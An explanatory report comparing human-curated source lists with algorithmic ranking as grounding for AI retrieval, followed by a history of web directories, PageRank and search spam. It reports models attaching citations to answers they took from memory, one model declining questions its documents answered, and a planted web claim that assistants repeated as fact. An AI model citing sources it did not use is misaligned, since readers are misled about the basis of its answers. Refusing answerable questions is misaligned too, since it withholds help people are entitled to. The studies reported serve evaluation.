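# Human-curated source lists and algorithmic ranking as grounding for AI retrieval

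## What does it mean to ground an AI answer in curated or ranked sources?

Grounding an AI answer means tying its statements to retrieved documents that support them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds documents for a question and a language model writes its answer from them. Chatbots that search the web work this way, and so do services that answer from an organisation's own files. A language model alone answers from patterns it learned in training, which readers cannot look up, and its training data ends at some date. Retrieval supplies newer text that readers can check.

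People or programs can choose which documents a model gets. A curated list is a set of websites or documents that people have chosen, using criteria they may or may not have written down. Algorithmic ranking orders pages by a computed score, such as one based on links or on similarity to the query. Open-web retrieval takes any page a search engine has indexed, in the order the engine ranks them. The choice between editors and programs is older than language models, since early web users already had both hand-made directories and search engines.

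*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term RAG and described a system that combined human curation with algorithmic ranking. The system's only source was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which people write and edit, and a program searched it.

### One question, step by step

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked a web-searching model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check the simple claim that Alex Chriss is PayPal's chief executive. Luna is the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026.

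The model first wrote a query about Chriss and PayPal's leadership and limited the search to paypal.com. A model can also answer without searching. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, questions about recent events, current prices and facts about people that might have changed call for a search, while the model can answer questions about established facts directly.

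The search engine then returned eighteen matching pages in ranked order. Commercial engines combine many signals to rank pages, but the arithmetic can be simple. The program that Lewis and colleagues used turned each question and each 100-word passage of Wikipedia into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that related texts got similar lists. It multiplied each number in the question's list by the corresponding number in the passage's list and added up the products. It then gave the model the passages with the highest sums, out of 21 million.

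On the open web, a model usually receives a result as a snippet, or short extract, and may open the page to read the rest. Luna opened none of the eighteen pages. It replied that the claim was accurate and cited a real but outdated article on the company's own site, paypal.com. In fact, Enrique Lores had become chief executive on 1 March.

Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of the episodes in which it searched. Walters and colleagues also gave seven model configurations the same frozen set of search results. Answers that rested on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. This is only a correlation, because models may open pages for different questions than the ones they answer from snippets. A smaller test, on 50 claims about sport, comes closer to showing a cause. A model named gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated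 claim 14 times when it had to find the right page among the results, but never when the researchers pasted the same page into its prompt. Getting a good page into the results, by whatever method, therefore does not guarantee a current answer.

An answer's citations may not include every source the model consulted. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a separate list of every URL consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations in the answer.

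### Where people can choose the sources

The first place to select sources is the index, the stored material that the search program looks through. A curated corpus is a collection of vetted documents that a system searches instead of the web. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested one at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The corpus held about 670 articles written by experts and approved by editors. A second version of the system searched the open web, so the two could answer the same questions.

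A developer can instead leave the index unchanged and filter the search. An allowlist names the only sources a system may use, and a blocklist names sources it may not use. OpenAI's search tool accepts up to 100 domains on either. In the company's example, a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, the allowlist has five medical sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization, and the blocklist has Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The first RAG system, by contrast, retrieved only from Wikipedia. Both choices are sound because a list should suit its purpose, and a source that is good enough for trivia may not be good enough for drug dosing.

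Ranking is a less strict way to control sources. A domain rating is a score for the reliability of a whole website, and may come from a rating organisation, a crowd or a model. The Icelandic fact-checking project esbvaktin.is, for example, sorts the websites it draws on by level of confidence. A ranking program can use such a score as a reliability prior, a weight that raises or lowers a source's rank before anyone reads its content.

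Einarsson and colleagues also used the same ratings in the model's prompt, which listed the sites that esbvaktin.is rates as "high confidence" and asked the model to prefer them, but did not enforce the preference. In a controlled comparison, the list raised the share of citations that went to those sites from 12% to 21%. Developers can also provide guidance during training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, mentions guidelines on how to weight search results of differing reliability as one kind of advice Anthropic may give them.

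Finally, someone can check the sources after the system has answered. For the Icelandic service, five experts reviewed 187 web-search answers and flagged at least one cited source in 65 of them, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Programs can do part of this work. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests the citations in reports from 14 models for working links, relevance to the topic and factual accuracy. When the models searched more, factual accuracy fell while the other two measures stayed steady, so checking only links and relevance would have missed the decline.

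The PayPal case shows why it matters where curation is applied. An allowlist would not have prevented the error, because paypal.com belongs on any sensible list of sources about PayPal. The error came from one old article, and a rule about whole websites cannot separate old articles from new ones. Someone could have caught it by pruning the index or checking the answer against the current page.

### Four meanings of "more honest"

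People who hope better sources will make AI "more honest" may want answers that are true, answers that their sources support, citations that show what the model relied on, or a system that indicates when it doesn't have an answer.

Whether a source supports an answer, whether the model took the answer from that source, and whether the answer is true are separate questions. Suppose someone asks an AI system when the footbridge in the invented town of Marsh End opened and who designed it. The system retrieves a county history that gives the year as 1931 but no designer. It answers that the bridge opened in 1931, citing the history, and that Ellen Voss designed it. The year is correct and the source supports it, but the model had the year from its training and added the citation afterwards, so the citation misleads the reader about where the answer came from. The designer is a guess, and the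 system should have said that it found no designer in its sources. Now suppose the history misprints the year as 1913, and the model copies it and cites the page. The source supports the answer and the citation accurately shows where it came from, but the answer is false.

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. In practice, a system can be one without being the other. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by drawing out a model's belief with one prompt and its statement under pressure with another, then comparing them. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. This approach depends on establishing what a model believes, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has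 no workable definition where researchers have no way to do so. Honesty is a little easier to assess in search systems because the retrieved pages are on record. For these systems, it can mean not misrepresenting what they have found or how sure they are.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple test for whether a source supports a sentence. The sentence passes if an ordinary listener would agree with it once "According to" and the source are added to the front. Simple inference is allowed, so a passage with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. The test deliberately excludes the quality of the source. The grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) likewise measures whether a response is consistent with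 the document the model received. A system can therefore score perfectly on grounding while repeating a bad source word for word, a gap that curation is meant to fill.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. To test for unfaithful citations, they took a phrase from a model's answer, inserted it into a different passage and ran the question again. A model that had used the original source should keep citing it. Cohere's Command R+ cited the altered passage in up to 57% of cases.

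Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with stricter controls on four much smaller models. In one run, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the citation moved to the cartoon. This happened for 9% to 15% of the standard model's claims on questions from three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 3% on a web-based dataset. These results show that the fault is common even under careful measurement. The lower figures do not show that models have improved since 2024, because the models and the scoring both differ.

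Experiments on one small model suggest a reason. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal signals between runs of Llama-3.1-8B given a relevant document and runs given an irrelevant one. They found that whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. If a model answers from memory and then cites a site from a curated list, the site's approval had no influence on the answer, yet the reader sees a vetted source beside it.

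Walters and colleagues call a citation "unfaithful" when the cited page contradicts the answer. This report calls that a failure of support.

**Abstention** means declining to answer or writing that the sources do not settle the question. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also count expressing high uncertainty or objecting to a faulty question, but not a direct answer without caveats. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), the ideal is to answer correctly when possible and otherwise abstain. Every model in that study fell short and often gave a wrong answer when the documents were inadequate. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 did notably well at declining when evidence was missing, but it also tended to decline questions that its documents did answer.

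Telling a model to abstain helps least in the most dangerous case, when a source contains a false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, and instructions to abstain failed to protect small models. A false answer is harder to spot than a missing one because it looks just like evidence and leaves no visible gap.

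### Why curation and ranking overlap

Human judgement shapes Google's ranking as a whole, even though people don't assess each page. Google says that nobody there decides whether a given source is "authoritative" or "trustworthy", and that people could not review hundreds of billions of changing pages. But it pays people to compare versions of its results, reports 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments, and uses the raters' judgements when it decides which changes to launch. In limited cases, its staff also block illegal or policy-violating content by hand. Google's guide to its ranking systems describes some that bring up local news, which someone had to decide to promote. The guide also confirms that the core ranking still uses PageRank, Google's original method of scoring pages by the links between them, and people chose those links when they wrote their pages. Introna and Nissenbaum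 (2007) argued in *Shaping the web* that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and favour others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident.

Curated collections still need a program to choose among their documents. The Icelandic service picks a handful of its 670 articles for each question by comparing vectors, much as the first RAG system did, and if it picks the wrong ones, the quality of the rest doesn't help. The allowlist in OpenAI's medical example has only five entries, but PubMed alone holds tens of millions of records, so ranking does nearly all the selecting within the list. Systems differ in how much people decide, and in whether they decide about documents, websites or the rules of a formula.

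### Three measures for the comparison

Coverage is the share of questions for which the available sources contain an adequate answer. It differs from the share of questions a system answers. On one standard set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer, because the model had learned it in training. The Icelandic corpus dates from 2011 to 2013 and has little information relevant to events of 2026. The model appropriately declined to answer questions about those events.

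Resistance to manipulation is how hard it is for an outsider to get false or self-serving material into the answers. It can be low on the open web. Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. A vetted corpus would have excluded that page, but also an honest page by an unknown author.

Bias is a systematic tilt towards some sources or viewpoints for reasons other than their quality. In 287 web-search answers about Iceland and the European Union, the Icelandic system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Curation can be just as biased, and Einarsson and colleagues were wary of letting a public body restrict the sources its system may use, even though their own experts had found much to object to in the open web.

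## How did hand-made directories compare with link-based search in coverage and quality?

In the 1990s, web users could look for websites in a directory, which people had reviewed and sorted by topic, or use a search engine, which collected pages automatically and matched their words to a query. The National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005) dates the first of each to 1993. The two competed for the same users on the same web for about a decade, so their history is the closest thing to a full-scale trial of human curation against algorithmic ranking.

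### How the directories worked

Jerry Yang and David Filo, two Stanford graduate students, started Yahoo in 1994 as a list of their favourite sites. As it grew, site owners submitted their sites' addresses, and employees known as surfers looked at each site, described it briefly and filed it under a topic. A site that tracked pollution went under Society and Culture, then Environment and Nature, then Pollution. In May 1996, *Wired* reported that the directory had more than 200,000 sites in 20,000 categories and almost 800,000 users a day. *Seek and Ye Shall Find (Maybe)*, a blog post on paradox1x, reprints part of the article.

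A search of the Yahoo Directory covered only what its editors had written. Search Engine Land's *The Yahoo Directory* (2014) compares this to a library card catalogue with about 25 words on each book. If an editor left an important keyword out of a description, few people would find the site. New sites also faced long delays from about 1996 to 1999. Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang gave a small mailing list of marketers a code, "(yahoo)", that got their submissions processed faster. Yahoo later charged $299 to review a site and another $299 for each year it stayed in the directory.

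The people who ran Yahoo knew they were exercising judgement. Srinivasan, who managed the "surfers" who classified sites, asked in her 1996 talk *Untangling the Web* how neutral a directory could be when "the mere act of classification is inherently editorial".

The Open Directory Project, usually called DMOZ after its address at directory.mozilla.org, used volunteers instead. Rich Skrenta and Bob Truel, engineers at Sun Microsystems, launched it in June 1998. Sullivan (2017) recalls in *RIP DMOZ* that critics were by then calling Yahoo too powerful and too difficult to get into. Netscape bought the project within months, and AOL then bought Netscape. Skrenta made the first categories by editing a list of Usenet newsgroups, the internet's older discussion forums, into a hierarchy. For instance, comp.ai.alife became Computers/AI/Artificial_Life.

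Would-be editors applied with samples of their work, and senior editors rejected most applicants. New editors started with one small category and could ask for larger ones. They worked through a queue of suggested sites, removing spam and duplicates and writing titles and descriptions in a common style. Webmasters long accused some editors of favouring their own sites. A program called Robozilla periodically visited every site in the directory to look for dead links. It sent any site that seemed to have moved or disappeared back to the queue, and when time permitted, an editor could try to find out where it had gone.

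Netscape let others reuse the listings, and AOL Search and Google both ran directories built on them.

### How much of the web did they cover?

DMOZ reached one million listings in October 1999 and two million ten months later, in August 2000. According to National Research Council figures, the number of active websites doubled about every ten months between late 1997 and late 2000, so for a while the volunteers kept pace. They then fell behind, taking fifteen months to add the third million and two years to add the fourth.

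| Date | DMOZ listings | Editors | A large search index near that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1998 | about 100,000 | about 4,500 | 100 million pages (AltaVista, 1997) |
| August 2000 | 2 million | – | 1.3 billion pages (Google, end of 2000) |
| February 2003 | 3.8 million | 55,084 | over 3 billion documents (Google, 2003) |
| December 2003 | 4 million | – | 4.3 billion pages (Google, February 2004) |
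| April 2013 | 5.2 million | 97,584 | – |
| February 2014 | 4.3 million | 89,252 | – |
| October 2015 | 4.0 million | – | – |

The index sizes for 1997 to 2004 come from the National Research Council. Reisner (2003), in *OpenDirectory*, recorded DMOZ's own totals for February 2003. By August 2005, Yahoo was announcing an index of 19.2 billion web documents as it competed with Google over whose index was larger, according to InternetNews' *Sizing Up the Search Competition*.

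The editor totals overstate the project's staffing because they include people who had long since stopped editing. In August 2006 about 7,330 editors were active, which left more than 500 listings per editor. They were already failing to keep some listings current. DMOZ had added links to individual CNN articles until 2004, and in January 2008 it deleted them all as outdated and not worth the effort of maintaining. Search Engine Roundtable's *DMOZ Drops Over 1 Million Sites From Directory?* (2014) reported that a million sites and 10,000 editors had disappeared from the totals without an announcement, and raised the possibility that the counter was faulty. The October 2015 figure suggests that the loss was real. AOL closed the directory on 17 March 2017.

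DMOZ had about one entry for every 650 pages in a search index in 2000 and one for every 1,100 in early 2004. These ratios exaggerate the gap because DMOZ mostly listed whole sites, and a site can have thousands of pages. A fairer measure is the share of topics for which a directory had any listing. In the late 1990s, IBM researchers searched a copy of the web for small groups of pages that all linked to the same few other pages, a sign that their creators shared an interest. The groups covered topics such as Australian fire brigades and Turkish student organisations in the United States. The researchers inspected about 400 groups at random, and Yahoo had no listing for about a quarter of them.

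Three-quarters is respectable coverage for a hand-made list, although many of those topics were six levels down in the hierarchy. The method could find only topics that already had several linked pages, so it missed the most obscure ones. Coverage was much worse where the directory relied on people to register themselves. In November 1996 Yahoo had about 50,000 personal home pages, and *Dynamic Reference Sifting* (1997) counted such directories as a failure.

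### Brin and Page's alternative

In 1998, Stanford students Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described a prototype called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They conceded that lists like Yahoo's were of high quality and covered popular topics well, but criticized them as subjective, expensive to build and maintain, slow to improve, and unable to cover every obscure topic. They offered no measurements, but other evidence supports most of these criticisms. Srinivasan had admitted the subjectivity herself, the listing delays and DMOZ's shrinking growth show the slowness and the cost, and the IBM sample provides a rough estimate of the missing topics.

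"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine" criticized existing search engines, which ranked pages mainly by the words on them, at least as strongly as it criticized hand-made directories. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own home page in the top ten results for its own name. Indexes had grown by orders of magnitude, but people still looked at only the first few tens of results, so a bigger index could make search worse. Advertisers also wrote pages to mislead the engines, so a better ranking needed evidence that a page's author didn't control.

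Brin and Page found that evidence in links. PageRank gives every page a score that depends on the scores of the pages linking to it:

r = αTr + (1−α)/N

N is the number of pages, and r is the list of their scores, which add up to one. T is a table of the links between pages. If page q has five outgoing links and one of them goes to page p, the entry for q and p is one-fifth. If q doesn't link to p, the entry is zero. Multiplying T by r divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to. α, usually 0.85, sets how much of a page's score comes from links. The last term gives every page the same small amount, whether or not other pages link to it. Since r is on both sides, a program starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

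Brin and Page explained the score with an imaginary "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links, now and then gets bored, and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. (They wrote d for α and printed the last term without dividing by N. The division is necessary for the scores to add up to one, but leaving it out doesn't change the order of the pages.)

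In a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, the scores settle at about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as high because its link comes from C, an important page that links only to A. B's link comes from A, which also links to C, so B receives only half of the score A passes on.

These links reflect human judgement, because somebody read a page, or at least knew of it, and decided to send their own readers there. Nobody paid them to rate it, and the program collects millions of these decisions at almost no cost. Some of the links came from directory editors. Brin and Page gave the example of a page with a single link, from Yahoo's home page, and argued that it was probably worth a look because Yahoo would be unlikely to link to something poor or broken. Not every link is a judgement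 of quality, because people also make links for navigation, for advertising or, once they know that links count, to cheat. Brin and Page suggested that the surfer could restart from a chosen group of pages instead of a random one, which would make the ranking much harder to mislead. The later method TrustRank builds on this idea.

### ARC against Yahoo

PageRank's theoretical appeal does not establish that its results were as good as an editor's. The most direct early test used a method related to PageRank. *Automatic resource compilation by analyzing hyperlink structure and associated text* (Chakrabarti, Dom and colleagues, 1998) described ARC, an IBM program that compiled the kind of list a directory editor would for a given topic.

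ARC first sent the topic to AltaVista and took 200 of the pages it returned. It added every page that linked to one of these or was linked from one, then repeated the step, ending up with a few hundred to 3,000 pages. It then scored each page as an authority and as a hub, using a method by team member Jon Kleinberg. An authority has a lot of information on the topic. A hub, such as an enthusiast's list of favourite sites, has many links to authorities. A page's hub score rises when it links to good authorities, and its authority score rises when good hubs link to it.

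This sounds circular, but a program can work it out by alternating between two sums. It sets every hub score h to 1 and computes the authority score a of each page q, then uses these to update the hub score of each page p:

a(q) = sum of w(p,q) × h(p), over all pages p that link to q

h(p) = sum of w(p,q) × a(q), over all pages q that p links to

ARC weights a link from page p to page q as 1 plus the number of times the topic's words appear within 50 characters of the link. For the topic "cheese", a link with one nearby mention of the word counts twice as much as a link with none. After about five rounds the leading pages stopped changing, and ARC listed the 15 best hubs and the 15 best authorities with no human editing. PageRank gives each page one score for all topics, and it gives little credit to a useful list of links that no other page links to. ARC could find such a list and use its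 links, so it was largely compiling a directory from other people's small directories.

Chakrabarti and colleagues chose 28 topics, including affirmative action, sushi, Lyme disease and classical guitar, and asked volunteers to compare ARC's lists with those of Yahoo and of Infoseek, which combined human and automatic work. Each volunteer spent 15 to 30 minutes exploring the web from the three lists, then scored each list out of ten for accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The volunteers returned 54 records on 27 of the topics.

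On average, ARC did about as well as Infoseek and somewhat worse than Yahoo. It did best on cheese, alcoholism and Zen Buddhism, and relatively badly on affirmative action and mutual funds, for which editors and enthusiasts had already made many careful lists. It came closer to the directories on accuracy than on coverage, which is odd for an automatic system. Chakrabarti and colleagues attributed the coverage result partly to presentation, because ARC printed bare links while the directories had summaries and showed where each topic fitted among others. Better presentation was by far the volunteers' most common request.

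The test supports little more than a conclusion of "roughly comparable". Each topic had about two reviews, so one person's taste could decide whether ARC won on a topic such as cheese. The volunteers also knew which list came from which source. The team deliberately let them know, because stripping Yahoo's lists down to a uniform format would have removed something users valued, but this meant the volunteers could favour a famous brand or the researchers who had asked for their help. Both directories already had a page for most of the topics, so they could not lose marks there for topics they lacked. This selection also helped ARC, which was built for broad topics.

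The IBM group then ran a blind test of Clever, the larger project to which ARC belonged. For each of 26 broad topics, they mixed ten pages from Clever, ten from Yahoo and ten from AltaVista into one list, and 37 users rated the pages without knowing their source. Clever won on 50% of topics and Yahoo on 19%, with no significant difference on the other 31%. AltaVista, which relied on matching words, didn't come first on any topic. With 1,369 ratings, this is stronger evidence than the first test, but it has its own bias. Clever supplied its top-ranked pages while Yahoo's were drawn at random from the relevant category, so users compared Clever's best with Yahoo's average. They also saw Yahoo's pages without the summaries that had helped it in the first test.

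A different group, Bruza, McArthur and Dennis (2000), studied the whole process of searching in a controlled experiment, with independent judges rating the relevance of what people opened. People who used a directory took longer than people who typed queries, and what they found was no more relevant. In the journal version, *Web searching* (Dennis, Bruza and McArthur, 2002), the directory was Yahoo and the search engine was Google. Together with the masked test, this makes it likely that by about 2000 link-based ranking had at least caught up with directories on quality for ordinary topics. Even so, in a mid-2000s comparison on 100 shopping queries, a directory's links were not significantly worse than those from a specialised shopping engine, which beat most of the other engines.

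### Do links measure quality?

In the ARC tests, ordinary users rated whole lists or pages of mixed kinds. In *Experiments in Social Data Mining*, Amento, Terveen and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether link scores pick out the sites that experts on a topic like. Their five topics were two musical acts, the Smashing Pumpkins and Tori Amos, and three television series, *The Simpsons*, *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and *Babylon 5*. They took 824 sites from the matching Yahoo categories and had three or four self-described experts per topic rate about 40 each, on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of the rated sites had each been picked as among the best by more than one participant in an earlier experiment.

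The experts agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.71, though it fell to 0.58 for Tori Amos. Amento and colleagues called a site good if most of its raters gave it 5 or more, and only 32% of the rated sites met that standard. Yahoo's editors had accepted all of them, so a directory listing showed that a site was on topic but was little evidence of its quality.

| Way of ranking the sites | Share of its top five that experts rated good |
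|---|---|
| Number of other sites linking to it | 76% |
| Kleinberg's authority score | 72% |
| PageRank | 72% |
| Number of pages on the site | 72% |
| Number of images on the site | 64% |
| Similarity of its text to the topic | 44% |

Ranking sites by links more than doubled the share of good sites compared with picking at random. But simply counting links worked as well as the two sophisticated formulas. So did counting the pages on a site, perhaps because people who write more pages put in more effort. The differences among the top five methods in the table were not statistically significant.

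The experiment does not show that PageRank was pointless, because every site came from Yahoo, where an editor had already removed the irrelevant ones. Much of the benefit of a formula like Kleinberg's lies in keeping popular but irrelevant pages out. The program also collected pages only from the listed sites, so the links it counted came from other sites in the same Yahoo category, which had been vetted too. A raw count would be far easier to fool on the open web, where anyone can add links. The experiment does support a division of labour in which people decide what is relevant and a simple program sorts it by quality, but five sets of fan sites are weak evidence that this would work for medicine or law.

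Amento and colleagues also asked 40 people to choose the 15 best sites on a topic. Half used Yahoo's ordinary list, and half used a program that showed link counts, page counts and small pictures for the same sites. Those with the extra information picked an average of 7.4 of the experts' top 15, against 4.5 for the Yahoo group, and took 38 minutes instead of 53. The program was also easier to use in other ways, so link counts can't explain the whole improvement.

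### Why did the directories decline?

Link-based search displaced hand-made directories partly because of scale, but also because programs became able to put the good pages first. The web was already too big for editors in 1997, when AltaVista had 100 million pages, hundreds of times the number of sites in Yahoo's directory. Yahoo was still the more popular service, evidently because users preferred a small good list to a huge bad one. For years it used search engines only as a backup for queries its directory couldn't answer, going through Open Text, AltaVista and Inktomi before turning to Google in 2000. In October 2002 Yahoo made Google's results its main listings and pushed its own directory into the background.

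Search Engine Land also takes this view, and its obituary for the Yahoo Directory attributes the directory's end to Google. Sullivan credits Google with combining a search of every page with the relevance that people had expected only from directories. These are recollections from the search industry, without usage data to support them, but the order of events and the user tests support the same conclusion.

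DMOZ's editors were unpaid, and by an unofficial estimate it overtook Yahoo's directory in size in April 2000, but it still lost its audience. This suggests that wages were not the main problem for directories. Labour did limit how they could respond, because editors, paid or not, could not describe every page on the web, and the more pages they listed, the more they had to recheck.

The business model mostly affected the timing of the directories' decline. By 2004, the National Research Council found, advertisements tied to particular searches were the main source of money for commercial search services, which gave companies a reason to invest in search instead of editors. But Google began selling advertising in 2000, after its ranking had won it a place on the portals of AOL and Netscape. Yahoo kept its directory open until the end of 2014, twelve years after demoting it, and AOL closed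 DMOZ because it no longer wanted to support it. Most people had stopped using both directories before they closed.

The evidence therefore favours better ranking, applied to an index that no group of editors could match. Google shut its own directory in July 2011. Neither wages nor a shortage of users can explain the closure, because the listings came from DMOZ, where volunteers did the editing, and the directory was offered alongside the most popular search engine in the world.

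## How was each system manipulated, and how was each biased?

A directory listing or a high search ranking brings a site visitors, and often money, so some site owners tried to get one without having a good site. They had to win over an editor or become one to get into a directory, and exploit the ranking formula to rise in a search engine. Both systems also favoured some sites even when nobody was cheating.

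### Editors, fees and lapsed domains

DMOZ, the volunteer directory, needed editors who knew their subjects, and such people may also have had businesses in the same field. An editor who owned a shop could list it promptly, describe it favorably and leave a competitor's shop in the queue. The competitor couldn't tell whether the delay was deliberate. Webmasters complained for years that editors favored their own sites and held back competitors'. The project had rules on conflicts of interest, and from 2003 anyone could report an editor through a public form and follow the complaint. None of this establishes how common the abuse was, and many accusers wanted listings for their own sites.

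The public also couldn't check how DMOZ dealt with the accused. Staff and senior editors discussed removals in a private forum without telling the editor concerned, and confidentiality rules barred them from explaining the decision afterwards. Some editors found out only when they could no longer log in. Two former editors claimed that staff had removed them for disagreeing about policy, particularly on copyright, and had used incivility as a pretext. A senior editor wrote that much of the confusion came from false or misleading statements by former editors. DMOZ's own guidelines document the secrecy, but outsiders couldn't establish the motives for removals because the rules kept former editors from proving their case and DMOZ from answering it.

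The best-documented case of unequal treatment at DMOZ involves Topix.com, a news site run by DMOZ co-founder Rich Skrenta. DMOZ's policies suggested submitting a site to only one category, but Topix.com had more than 17,000 listings in October 2007. A news site with pages on many places and subjects could fit many categories, so the listings don't prove that anyone cheated, but they do show that the one-category policy did not hold for everyone. In DMOZ's early years, its staff had also given companies such as CNN and *Rolling Stone* editing access so that they could list their own pages.

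Yahoo openly charged for review. It first sold faster review alongside a free queue, then dropped the free option. Yahoo kept the fee even if it rejected the site. But accepted sites paid again every year, so Yahoo had a financial reason to accept them, whether or not this swayed its editors. The fee also kept out people who had a useful page but couldn't afford to pay.

Zeal, a directory that the search company LookSmart bought in 2000, reserved commercial sites for its paid editors and left the rest to volunteers who had passed a test on the guidelines. This made it harder for volunteers to promote their own shops, but it gave the paid editors more power over businesses.

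Some manipulators bypassed editors by buying web addresses whose registration had lapsed, along with any directory listing attached to them. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) explains that spammers want such addresses because other sites still link to them, former visitors still return, and some search engines treat an old address as a sign of quality. Addresses listed in DMOZ were especially attractive because the listing could improve a site's search ranking. Editors regularly removed expired domains, but the link checker Robozilla could miss an address that a new owner had already put back online.

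Corrupt listings were also more valuable because directories affected search rankings. In September 2006, DMOZ knew of 551 other websites that used its data, and others used it without following the licence. Each copy could add another link to the listed site, so an editor who favoured a friend could influence search engines as well as the directory's readers.

### Fooling a formula

A common way to rank pages by their words starts with term frequency, the share of a page's words that match the query. In Farooq's example, a 30-word page that contains "ipod" 15 times has a term frequency of 0.5 for that word. The engine then gives extra weight to words that few other pages contain. Spammers can raise a word's term frequency by repeating it on their own pages, which is called keyword stuffing, though they can't control what other people write. They can repeat a few words to rank for one query,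 or add a huge number of unrelated words to appear for many rare queries.

Pages stuffed with keywords look strange to readers, so spammers hide the stuffing. They may print the extra words in the same colour as the background. They may also use cloaking, which means sending the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, a different version from the one people see.

A link farm is a group of pages that someone creates to link to a target page, so that the target's author again controls the evidence PageRank uses. It works because even a page with no readers and no incoming links has a small minimum score to pass on. Suppose a spammer creates 100 pages that link only to the target. With the usual setting, each one passes on 85% of its score, so the target's score rises to 86 times the minimum. If the target links back to those 100 pages and to nothing else, the score circulates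 among them and the target reaches about 310 times the minimum.

Mishne, Carmel and Lempel noted in AIRWeb's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005) that a crude link farm is fairly easy to spot from the pattern of its links. They were more worried about comment spam. A spammer could write a simple program to post blog comments with links intended for crawlers, so nobody had to click on them. The target page then benefited from the blogs' good standing, even though their owners had never endorsed it.

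Mishne and his co-authors tried to detect these links by comparing the words in a blog post, in the comment and on the page it linked to. A comment that links a personal diary to an adult site will probably share few words with the diary. Google, Yahoo and MSN had meanwhile backed a tag called "nofollow", which blogs could add to a link to tell search engines not to trust it. Bloggers disagreed about the tag because it could also take credit away from honest links. Yahoo's search blog had announced the tag but was not yet using it.

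Paid links are harder to detect because they can appear on a real page, in sensible text, among links that the site owner chose for their quality. The payment is usually private and buys the endorsement itself, whereas Yahoo's public fee bought an editor's review.

One of the best-known manipulations of Google was a political joke. In 2006, a search for "miserable failure" returned pages associated with George W. Bush and the film-maker Michael Moore. Search engines treat the clickable words of a link as a description of the page it leads to, so a page can rank highly for a phrase that doesn't appear on it if enough people use that phrase to link to it. Adam Mathes started the practice, which became known as Google bombing, in 2001, when he asked readers of his blog to link to a friend's blog with the words "talentless hack". Search engines are normally designed to count links that real people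 choose to make, as these were, but the people making them had agreed on the words in advance.

### A year of product searches

Several of these methods were still working two decades later. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked search results for 7,392 product queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from August 2022 to September 2023. For most of that time, they collected the top 20 results about every two weeks from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results.

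The researchers counted affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when readers follow them or buy something. They also sorted the websites that appeared most often by hand into groups such as shops, magazines, genuine review sites and spam. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a stored collection of popular pages only by their text.

| Source of the pages | Pages with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
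|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
| The whole stored collection | 2.35% | – |

On Google and Bing, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text. An affiliate link doesn't make a page spam, since a careful reviewer can earn a commission too. But only one of the 45 most frequent sites in Google's results was a genuine review site that did its own testing. The comparison makes ChatNoir, the simpler engine, look better than it is, because spammers have little reason to target it. Reviews of any kind also made up only 39% of its results, compared with 54% of Google's.

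Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the year. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a change, and two changes in August and September 2022 removed several of them entirely. Affiliate pages then slowly regained their places until the next change. Bing also improved, with the number of affiliate links on its most heavily loaded pages falling by almost 70% between February and August 2023.

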